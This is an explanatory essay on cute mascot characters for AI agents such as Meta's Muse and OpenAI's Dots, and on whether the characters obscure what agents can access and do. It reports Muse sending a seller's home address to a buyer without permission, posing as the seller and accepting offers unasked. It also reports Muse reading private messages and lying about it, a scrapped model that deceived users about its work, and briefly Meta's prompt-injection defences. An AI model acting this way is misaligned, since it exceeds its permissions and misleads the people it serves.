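To stay safe, users have to separate pretence from fact in what an assistant tells them, as readers of a historical novel separate the invented love affair from the real battle. This is often easy. When a cute travel assistant writes "I'm so excited for your trip!", few people will take the excitement literally. When it writes "Your visa is valid until June", they can see that this is a factual claim and check the visa. "I double-checked everything with the airline, just for you!" is harder to sort because it sounds like part of the character's eager personality, but it is also a claim about what the software did, and the assistant may never have contacted the airline.

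## Whether a cute character hides what an agent can access and do

A traveller who doubts that an assistant contacted the airline can ring the airline and ask. It is harder to keep track of which accounts an agent can open, what it may send from them, and who else sees the information. Some critics argue that a cute character keeps people from thinking about these questions. They call such a character a dark pattern, a design that leads users to choices they would not make if they understood them. One example of a dark pattern is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel.

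To support the claim that a cute character hides what an agent can access and do, a critic has to show that the design changes people's choices and that those people would choose differently if they knew more. If a smiling character persuades someone to connect their email, and they would have been happy to connect it after reading the full privacy policy, the character has saved them some worry and reading.

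### Home robots that look helpless

In *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots*, Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell (2019) discuss small household robots with cameras, microphones and an internet connection. They argue that the immediate pleasure of a cute robot distracts people from the long-term decision of whether to live with a machine that records the household. Some studies link cuteness to impulse buying, according to an article about such robots in The Conversation. The article also cites Jonathan Chapman, who studies why people keep or discard objects. He compares a cute object to a film that has an incredible opening line and then just repeats it.

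The finding that students ate more ice cream with a whimsical scoop gives this claim some indirect support. But if the charm wears off quickly, the owner can put the robot in a cupboard. The information it has collected may last much longer than the charm or the robot. Someone who connects a mailbox to an amusing character in the first week may likewise not think to disconnect it for years, even after the fun has worn off.

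Lacey and Caudwell also argue that cuteness deprives people of some conscious choice. They say baby-like features push our "Darwinian buttons", a phrase from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, so people warm to the robot before they have thought about it. Experiments provide evidence for the quick warm feeling, but not necessarily for the loss of choice. In Kuraguchi and colleagues' experiment, women leaned towards cute animals and objects for only about five seconds. Most people take longer than that to decide to buy a robot, but they may press "Allow" sooner, so a brief feeling could matter more when an agent asks for access while its character is waving at them.

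The article in The Conversation also claims that designers arouse feelings to collect data. It draws on Luke Stark, a scholar of digital media, who argues that people guard their privacy less when they feel warmly about a device. The robots strengthen this feeling by seeming weak. Some have no limbs, some can't speak and some can't move, so they need help and information from their owners, who appear to be in charge.

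According to the article, designers could have built a robot that did everything but deliberately held back. That is doubtful, since companies have ordinary reasons to leave off robot arms, which are expensive and can hurt people. The limbless robots at least looked about as helpless as they were, whereas Muse looks just as harmless but can send mail and spend money.

The law professor Ryan Calo objects that with any technology in the home, cute or not, "someone else designed and controls it", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026). A user who has named and dressed a character can easily forget this.

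### From greenwashing to cutewashing

By the autumn of 2026, several writers had adapted the word "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. In *Don't Believe His Lies*, Dellinger (2026) warned that the public might let Meta "chibi-wash" its image. (Chibi is a Japanese style of drawing small characters with big heads.) A week later, the media scholar Nicolle Lamerichs (2026) published an essay titled *On Cutewashing*. She thinks cuteness is popular in hard times because people can't control rents or the climate but can feel better by buying a Hello Kitty keychain.

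Dellinger is mainly concerned with Meta's reputation. He thinks people are forgetting the company's long record of exploiting personal data. But a useful product can improve a company's image without a mascot, and he attributes the change in opinion first to Muse being good. Reviewers were already impressed when Jolly arrived.

In November, a group of scholars of digital technology wrote in The Conversation that Hello Kitty toys and Tamagotchis were largely harmless because they couldn't read their owners' messages or use their accounts. With an AI agent, they argue, cuteness can make people less sceptical, so that they grant broad permissions and don't read the fine print. Attachment then makes it harder to stop using the agent. The article is also available from Samoa News as *AI agents with friendly faces and adorable bodies can distract you* (2026).

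They state as a research finding that people confide more in a friendly character than in a plain tool, but they do not describe the research. Most of their other claims are about what cuteness "can" do, which makes them hard to dispute or weigh. Their most telling example is Pickle, a personal AI app represented by a floating purple animal with big eyes. Pickle's makers promise in their promotional material that people will talk and share more with "something alive you grow attached to". Sales pitches are often wrong, so this doesn't prove that people will share more, but if they do, the makers can't claim it was unintended.

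In *Anthropomorphization and beyond*, Scorici, Schultz and Seele (2022) define a related idea, "humanwashing", as using AI-enabled machines in ways that mislead people, intentionally or not, about what the machines can do. A company might make a human-like robot seem cleverer than it is, or draw attention away from its more dangerous uses. They discuss Boston Dynamics, which began designing robots with American military funding and promotes them in videos that spread widely on social media. Viewers have to guess what the robots can do and what the company intends to do with them, while the company knows both.

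Scorici and colleagues propose a concept without testing it, and they write about human-like machines, which need not be cute. Their definition is still useful because it requires people to be wrong about something. Pluto-kun's video gave viewers a misleading fact about plutonium. Jolly makes no claim about what Muse can access, and Meta lists much of it openly. If Jolly hides anything, it does so by distracting users who might otherwise have read the list.

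Jolly is Muse's default face, and new users can customize it. Sessa (2026), in *I nuovi agenti AI sono troppo carini per essere innocui*, an article for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, says that while users are having fun with this, they may lose sight of what they are giving the agent access to. Researchers could test this by asking people, just after they had set up an agent, to list everything it could now read and do. If people who spent five minutes dressing a character made worse lists than people who spent five minutes choosing a color scheme, that would show that dressing the character distracted them.

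### What Muse can reach

Meta has built connections from Muse to email, Instagram, Facebook and other services, including some that control a user's car or home, and Muse can write more connections for itself. The company's most detailed account of the risks is *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by one of its engineers, Sheasha (2026). He recalls that the team had never before left software unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars and the ability to run commands on a computer, and that it "didn't always work out as planned".

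Meta designed Muse on the assumption that someone may be attacking it, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it reads. Meta therefore confines the agent to a sealed-off part of its cloud computer and keeps real passwords in another part, which the agent can't read. Separate models look for signs of an attack. A second agent, the Sentinel, checks what Muse sends out, and Muse cannot overrule it. Meta also pays outsiders up to $300,000 for finding weaknesses, or up to $130,000 for hidden instructions that succeed against one user.

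These measures mainly protect users from attackers and limit the damage an attack can do. They didn't prevent an incident that Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises from the Guardian's report. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had connected Muse to Facebook Marketplace, where he was selling a keyboard. When a buyer called Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, Muse replied at once that it was. It agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address.

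Several hours later Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The family left after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse apologised for being "tied up". Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit, or that Muse had given out his address. He said that he had entered the address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse had also accepted low offers without asking him. Muse later wrote that it had "never asked for consent".

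Meta began an investigation. At the time, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. Either answer undermines Meta's promise at launch that each person stays in control of their Muse. If Muse had permission, even a professional reviewer had not understood what he was permitting. A system that looks for attacks may also have had little reason to stop the message, because sellers send buyers their addresses every day.

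Jolly probably had little to do with this. Robb assumed that Muse would ask him before inviting anyone over, and someone who had only ever seen a plain text box could have assumed the same. Usman never saw the character and thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. Showing the character next to the messages would have helped him see that software was writing them.

In another case, TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that the agent looked through a writer's texts and then lied about what it was doing. These two incidents don't show how often Muse fails. People had downloaded it 3 million times by late September, and many failures may go unnoticed unless they have an obvious consequence, such as a stranger coming to the door.

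Some of the risks exist even when Muse does what it is told. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle advises people not to install it, because attackers who get malware onto a user's device could use the agent to take over that person's "digital life". Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, objects to giving Meta so much access because of what he calls its problematic history with user data. Amazon has blocked Muse from its website. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responds that Muse can't read the passwords and card numbers it uses. He has also promised a stricter mode in which "even Meta can't access the information", which implies that Meta can access at least some of it in the ordinary mode.

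The privacy group EPIC points out in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's best interest, as a lawyer or an estate agent might, though it has no such duty. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta will earn more when users buy more. A loyal-looking character could reinforce the impression that the software has a duty to its user.

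Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse may remember details about its users' friends, families and contacts, who can't opt out. If a character persuades someone to connect their email, that decision also affects everyone who has written to them.

Sheasha acknowledges that "Muse can and will still make mistakes". He hopes to give readers a sense of "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice", which is close to a definition of trust calibration. But Meta published his warning in a technical post that takes 20 minutes to read, while Jolly has been on billboards and television, so many more people will see the mascot than read the warning. That difference is the strongest argument for calling this cutewashing.

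### Toys for adults

The mascots may also attract people who aren't supposed to use the agents. Muse is only for adults, but Jolly looks like a toy. In a statement on 30 September, cited by Sataua, Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, objected to Meta and OpenAI giving their agents characters that appeal to children. In November, child-safety campaigners and AI experts gave similar warnings about Muse and the Muse Charm, the keychain device. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reports that they see severe risks for children and teenagers in combining a cuddly design with microphones that can record what is happening nearby.

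An age limit restricts who may open an account, but a six-year-old may still want the furry Charm on a parent's keys, and might well end up holding it and talking to it when bored. Children are also more likely than most adults to treat a machine as if it has a mind, as Perugia and colleagues warned about cute robots, and they are too young to understand what it records.

Companies can reasonably reply that adults like cute things too. An adult fan of Pipo-kun took charge of making the plush toy, and Japanese banks use mascots even though they lend to adults. So a cute design is weak evidence that Meta is trying to reach children. But Fairplay's objection doesn't depend on Meta's intentions. If the character attracts children to a product that Meta considers unsuitable for them, that is a drawback of the design, and a plain symbol would avoid most of it.

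Muse would receive much of a child's information whether or not its character was cute, because a parent who connects their mail gives it access to school notices, doctor's appointments and party invitations. Fairplay's objection concerns whether children use the agent themselves, and only figures on under-age use would show how often they do.

### What a blue cloud can do

A user can know exactly which accounts an agent can open and still underestimate how much it could do with them. What an agent can do depends on both its access and its skill, so two agents with access to the same accounts may be able to do very different things.

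OpenAI's Dots have highly capable software behind a playful look. On 28 September 2026, the day before launching Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Chief executive Sam Altman and other executives then assured the public that Dots would run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. This account comes from *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

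Platformer's Casey Newton tried a Dot called Kicker, a pillowy blue cloud. It drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and helped fill out an insurance form by finding a lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of work and required 15 minutes of his own effort. He was impressed but thought the risks to privacy and security were real. The analyst Benedict Evans criticized the launch video for its "childish anthropomorphism".

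A blue cloud character doesn't show users that an agent can find a lease and write to a lawyer, but neither does a plain text box, which people have used for decades to search for recipes. The character is worse than the text box only if it makes people think the agent is weaker than they would otherwise assume. The evidence on this is mixed. Nittono's students rated the word *kawaii* as weak and slow, and people expected less of a travel bot described as a toddler. But people who found a smart speaker cuter expected it to perform better.

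If the look does make a Dot seem weak, users could make two opposite mistakes. They might undertrust it by not giving it an insurance form that it could fill out well. They might also overtrust it, leaving it connected to their company's files because they can't imagine it doing any harm there. Researchers who asked users only how much they trusted their Dot could miss both mistakes.

If OpenAI had launched Dots with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it scrapped, the characters could have worn the same berets and bow ties while telling users about work that no one had done. Users can't tell from the character which of the two models is behind it. They learned of the difference because OpenAI announced it and journalists reported it.

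### Whether the mascot or the work wins access

Many people are still wary of agents. In a Vogue Business survey cited by Sataua, 72% of respondents would not share their card details. That figure might seem surprising if cute mascots easily overcame people's caution.

The survey doesn't measure the mascots' effect, though. Fortune first reported its results on 11 September, three days after Muse launched without a cute character and well before OpenAI unveiled Dots, so respondents are unlikely to have had either in mind. People who refuse in a survey may also agree when a purchase takes only one tap. And even if a mascot didn't win over the 72%, it could still do harm by making the remaining 28% less careful.

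A better reply to the critics is that people have an obvious reason to grant access apart from the mascot, because the agent can't do the work without it. Kicker needed to see Newton's calendar to notice that a radio interview clashed with a meeting. ABC News mentions users whose Muse cancelled forgotten subscriptions or negotiated a lower internet bill. People who hear about this may connect their accounts to save money, whatever the agent looks like.

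Default settings may matter as well. If an agent can send messages unless the user forbids it, many users will allow it by doing nothing. Critics might then blame the cute character for a choice that the default made likely, and overlook the more important part of the design. A company could also use a charming set-up to hurry people past a default they would have changed.

None of the experiments described so far counted how many accounts people connected to a cute agent and to a plain one. Research on human-like assistants addresses the question a little more directly. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that trust and attachment may lead people to give up privacy without meaning to. It cites a finding that people see assistants with fluent, human-like speech as more intelligent and competent, and are then more likely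 to trust them with more tasks. It also cites a study in which users who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one, which supports the claim that attachment makes an agent harder to leave.

But Akbulut and colleagues also report that human-like robots in healthcare can make people feel ashamed, so that they hold back important information. People may therefore reveal less to a friendly presence when they fear it will judge them. If fewer people feel judged by a small furry egg than by a robot with a human face, a cute character could draw out more information than a human-like one. Experiments on cuteness itself would be needed to test this.

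An experiment could also test whether a cute character is a dark pattern, but it would have to measure more than the number of permissions people grant. Suppose researchers show 1,000 people an agent with a plain symbol and another 1,000 the same agent with a cute character. Both groups see the same request for access to their mail, and 500 people agree in the plain group and 560 in the cute group. The difference of 60 doesn't show whether the extra permissions are good or bad for the users.

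A week later, the researchers show everyone who agreed a plain list of what the agent has read and sent, without the character, and ask whether they want to continue. In the plain group, 450 of the 500 say yes. If 505 of the 560 in the cute group say yes, the character led 55 more people to accept an agent they still wanted after seeing the facts, and only 5 more to accept one they regretted. It would mostly have removed excessive fear. If only 455 of them say yes, the character led to 5 more satisfied users and 55 more who wish they had refused, which would make it a dark pattern in the full sense of the term.

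The list would have to include what the agent told other people. A list that said only "keyboard sold" might have satisfied Robb until he saw that the agent had also sent a stranger his address.

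## Designs that keep a friendly character and inform the user

A list of what an agent has read and sent informs users only after the agent has acted. The best argument for a cute persona is that the character is already on the screen while users are deciding whether to check a booking or approve a message. It could help them decide, but only if its face changes with the state of the system.

The assistant in the earlier example gets 40% of its bookings wrong, and the user loses 1 unit for each check and 5 for each missed error. In this version, its character frowns over 80% of the wrong bookings and 20% of the right ones, and smiles over the rest. In 100 bookings it frowns over 44, of which 32 are wrong, and smiles over 56, of which 8 are wrong. A booking with a smile has a 14% chance of being wrong, below the 20% at which checking is worthwhile. A user who checks only the bookings with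 a frown loses 44 units to checks and 40 to missed errors, a total of 84, compared with 100 for checking everything.

A colored dot could give the same signal, but people may notice a face sooner and understand a frown without instructions.

But the frown usually depends on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and models are often too confident. Suppose the character frowns over only 30% of the wrong bookings and 10% of the right ones. It then smiles over 82 bookings, 28 of them wrong. A user who trusts the smile loses 158 units, and would have done much better to ignore the character and check every booking.

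### What people make of stated confidence

*U-Lens* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly displayed uncertainty as numbers, graphics or hedged wording. The evidence on expressive characters therefore has to come from studies of those formats.

Warren, Eser and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong. Many participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned at random, so it did not indicate whether the answer was right.

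People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. So a meaningless confidence label affected their judgment about as much as whether the answer was right, though neither had much effect. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.42 points on average, and it fell most after confident errors. A company therefore has some reason not to exaggerate its agent's confidence, but only if users find out about the errors.

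Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A frown is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that the answer is doubtful, that a login failed or that the character is supposed to be grumpy.

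In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether uncertainty displays help people decide correctly. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, and the others saw a bar for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on doubtful words.

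None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without one got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no display (73% versus 67%). People who saw scores for each step clicked fewer links and searched less, perhaps because reading the detailed display felt like checking the answer.

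The bar is the most like a facial expression because it gives one signal for the whole answer. People who saw it reported searching the internet for 53% of the questions the AI got wrong and 38% of those it got right. Without a display, the figures were 57% and 48%. The bar may have saved people some effort checking correct answers, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the displays didn't help more because the model's estimates were often overconfident.

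In an earlier experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when a model wrote "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. This result favors a character, which can say "I'm not sure" naturally, whereas the phrase sounds a little odd coming from a form. But the phrase helps users only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and an assistant with a shy personality might add it to every answer.

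### Showing when the agent acts

The animated cues on OpenAI's Dots show that an agent is busy. A more informative character would move differently when it reads, sends or pays. Before sending a message, it could hold up an envelope with the recipient's name. If Muse's character had done this when Matt Robb was selling his keyboard, he might have noticed that it was about to send his address to a stranger.

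There is little direct evidence on such movements. The closest comes from *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), in which pedestrians encountered a driverless vehicle that displayed its confidence level. They trusted it more when it displayed high confidence. Twelve participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, partly because this suggested honesty, while eight said they would trust it less. The words "Pedestrian Detected" reassured people about what the vehicle had detected, but a figure such as 20% made them question what it was doing. An agent's users may likewise find "sending your address to Usman" easier to act on than a confidence level.

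The character's movements should depend on the system's record of what it has opened and sent, not on the model's own account of its work. Otherwise, a model as deceptive as the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra could make the character mime checking a calendar that the model had never opened. Users won't see even an accurate animation if the phone is in their pocket, so important actions need to wait for approval.

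People also tune out security warnings the more they see them, according to Brigham Young University research described in Hollingshead (2018). In that research, slight changes in a warning's appearance made people heed it 20 percent more of the time. A character can easily vary its appearance, but it may also appear all day with greetings, jokes and birthday reminders. Users who have learned to swipe these away may swipe away its warnings too.

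### A puppy on a security warning

In *Improving the Effect of Security Warning with a Stimulus of “Kawaii”*, the Japanese researchers Minakawa and Takada (2020) tried using cuteness to make people more careful. They recruited people online for what they presented as a ten-question survey about information security. After the ninth question, a security warning appeared. Some people saw it with a photograph of a puppy in the corner, some with a picture that wasn't cute, and the rest with the usual warning symbol. The warnings were otherwise identical.

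| Picture in the warning | People | Recognised the warning's text afterwards | Chose the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 29 | 52% | 93% |
| Picture that wasn't cute | 22 | 41% | 91% |
| Usual symbol | 33 | 21% | 79% |

People picked the text they had seen from six options, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Those who saw the usual symbol did little better than that. The puppy group did reliably better, without taking longer to respond. The differences in what people chose to do were not statistically reliable, partly because most people chose the safe option.

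Minakawa and Takada attribute the result to the puppy's cuteness, but they don't report a direct comparison between the two pictures. With so few people, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Any unexpected picture, cute or not, might make people read a warning. Each person also saw the warning only once, and after many viewings a puppy might be as easy to ignore as a warning triangle. Three quarters of the participants guessed that the warning was part of the experiment, which may have made them more careful than usual.

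Still, the effect was in the opposite direction from that of the health warning in which a cute virus made people perceive less risk. The virus character depicted the hazard, while the puppy only appeared beside the message. A warning about an agent's own access is also a warning about the character that represents the agent. A cute Jolly is like the puppy when it warns of a phishing email, but more like the virus when it warns about what Muse can do with your mailbox.

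### Consent screens and honest roles

Designers could keep the character off the screen where users grant access, as the Tokyo police keep Pipo-kun off summonses. The character could first explain why the agent needs access to the user's mailbox. A plain screen would then present the request in the company's name and list what the agent could read, what it could send without asking, and how to withdraw permission.

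Plain screens fail too, mostly because people don't read them. After a charming introduction, a sober page may look like a formality. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani would replace the signature people give automatically with a conversation in which the machine explains its goals, methods and risks, using examples. That might hold people's attention better, but the machine requesting access would also have to explain the reasons to refuse it. A compromise is to let the character give the examples and have the user answer on a plain screen. Nobody seems to have tested whether people understand more that way.

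A character can also inform users through its role. If an agent sorts newsletters well but books travel badly, a company could present it as a mail clerk that is still learning to book trips. That gives users a reason to check the bookings, which a cheerful "personal assistant" does not. The role will mislead users if the company hasn't measured the agent's error rates, or if an update changes those rates and the company doesn't revise the role. A modest role may also put off new users, as the "toddler" label did for the travel bot.

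In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) surveyed 80 smartphone users about times when they disliked how automated systems spoke to them, then studied 11 of them more closely. Participants disliked casual, friend-like language when it didn't suit the system's role. They also objected to apps that guilt-tripped, nagged or mothered them, or were passive-aggressive. A character that looks hurt when its user refuses a permission would combine several of these behaviours.

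### Apple's plainer Siri

Apple has taken the opposite approach with the new Siri. John Ternus, who became the company's chief executive in September 2026, told a French television programme that Siri was an assistant and not a friend. He said it would "kind of resist any attempts to create a relationship" (Blake, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be Your Friend’*). According to *Cute AI mascots*, the new Siri is greyer and plainer than Muse or Dots, and discourages long conversations.

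In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, rejected the idea of Siri as a companion. Bonggolto (2026), in *Apple’s upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend*, adds that Siri can end a conversation and has locked some testers out of one after inappropriate requests. Apple also says it designed Siri not to flatter users, as Moon (2026) reports in *Apple says Siri AI won't suck up to you*.

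Apple has changed both Siri's look and its manner. The manner probably matters more for accuracy, as the experiments with warm models suggest. A company could therefore put a cute face on an assistant that avoids flattery, as Apple wants Siri to.

A plain design can still display uncertainty and list permissions. It loses any extra attention a face attracts, and it may not persuade some overly fearful users to try a useful tool when a friendlier character would have. Plainness can also affect trust, since a sober grey assistant from a famous company might look more competent than it is, much as medical clothes helped the doctors in the German health study.

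Apple has not yet given Siri broad freedom to act, which would be the hardest test. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported on 3 November that Ternus wants to give Siri agentic tools, but only once Apple can be sure users understand the risks. Six days later, Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, wrote that Ternus was pressing engineers to speed up and that such a Siri could arrive in 2027. Leaving out the mascot will not by itself make users understand the risks.

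The philosopher Evan Selinger takes a position between the two approaches. In *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, published on the Blog of the APA, he argues that AI systems should have only the human-like qualities they need to do their job well, and that developers should have to justify any others. Under this rule, a frown that reliably marks doubtful bookings would be acceptable, but developers would need a better reason for rosy cheeks than that people like them.

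### Four levels of deception

Babel and colleagues sort designs into levels based on three qualities a design can suggest a machine has: humanlikeness (it looks or talks like a person), agency (it has aims of its own) and selfhood (it has feelings and a lasting identity). They call a design deceptive if it leads people to believe that a machine has human qualities it lacks, even if the designer didn't intend this.

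| Level | What the machine claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak |
| 1, transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" |
| 2, implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3, explicit | Selfhood as well | A companion that says it misses you |

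They want Level 1 to be the standard for most products. Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and Level 3 is for rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide. A machine can change level with a single sentence. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" jumps to Level 3, but it returns to Level 1 if it adds that it is only a robot and can't really love things.

This framework puts a travel assistant that says it is "so excited" about your trip at Level 3 unless something corrects the claim. That seems severe for a phrase that few people take literally. The framework is a draft for discussion, and its levels don't measure how many users a design deceives.

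Avoiding claims to human traits addresses only some of what matters for trust. A silent, furry character might make no such claims and still make people less wary. An agent can truthfully say "I am just a robot" whether it gets every booking right or gets 40% wrong, so the statement doesn't tell users how reliable it is. The most informative designs can also look deceptive, because a worried face or the words "I'm not sure" suggest a mind that worries. A company could keep the worried face as a useful signal by explaining once, in plain words, that it stands for an estimate of error.

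### Rules in Europe and China

Babel and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior, and that Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled the ban for February 2025 and the disclosure requirement for August 2026.

Neither article is about cuteness. The ban covers techniques that cause significant harm or are likely to, so a regulator would have to show much more than a character's charm. The disclosure duty does little for people who installed Muse and dressed its character themselves, since they already know it is an AI. It would matter more to someone like Usman, who thought he was writing to the seller, but that happened in Canada. OpenAI also left the European Economic Area out of the launch of Dots.

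The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued newer rules on human-like AI on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the rules respond to the dangers of emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they limit how models may behave and make providers liable for breaches.

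The final rules are narrower than the draft, which applied to services that imitate human personality "and/or" engage people emotionally, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The final version covers services that do both and sustain the emotional interaction. It exempts ordinary customer service and question-answering tools, among others, according to Just Security. The rules probably cover a cute companion that chats every evening, but they may not cover a cute agent that only books trains, even though that agent can spend its user's money.

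Neither set of rules requires a character's expression to match the quality of its work. A company could tell everyone that its agent is an AI, avoid making users emotionally dependent on it, and still give it a permanently confident smile even if the agent is unreliable.

### A test with three versions

A company could test how its character affects users by randomly assigning new users to one of three versions of the same agent. One would have a cute character, one a neutral figure that moves the same way, and one no character. The wording, model and permission screens would be identical. Comparing the cute and neutral versions would show the effect of cuteness, and comparing the neutral version with the one that has no character would show the effect of having any character at all.

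*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversations record what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Chat logs would therefore not be enough, and the company would need to measure three things directly.

The first measure is how many errors users catch. Over several weeks, the company would plant harmless mistakes in drafts and bookings, with more in the bookings, and stop any that users missed before they took effect. It would also count how many correct items users checked, since someone who checks everything catches every error but gains little from having an agent.

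In a test of permissions, the agent would ask for some access it needs and some it doesn't. Suppose users without a character grant 60% of the necessary requests and 30% of the unnecessary ones, while users with the cute character grant 75% and 45%. The character has made people more willing to say yes but no better at telling the requests apart. If users with the character instead grant 75% and 30%, it has removed only the fear that stopped them from granting necessary requests.

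Finally, users would list what the agent can read, send and buy, and estimate how many of its next twenty emails and next twenty bookings will be wrong. Comparing their answers with the permission settings and the actual error rates would reveal misunderstandings that asking about trust would not.

The test would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 56% in the share who grant a permission, a small number for a product as popular as Muse. Participants would have to agree beforehand to a study with planted errors, which might make them more watchful, but this would affect all three groups. The company could then add a fourth version, whose cute character frowned when the system's measured risk of error was high, to see whether users checked the bookings that most needed checking.
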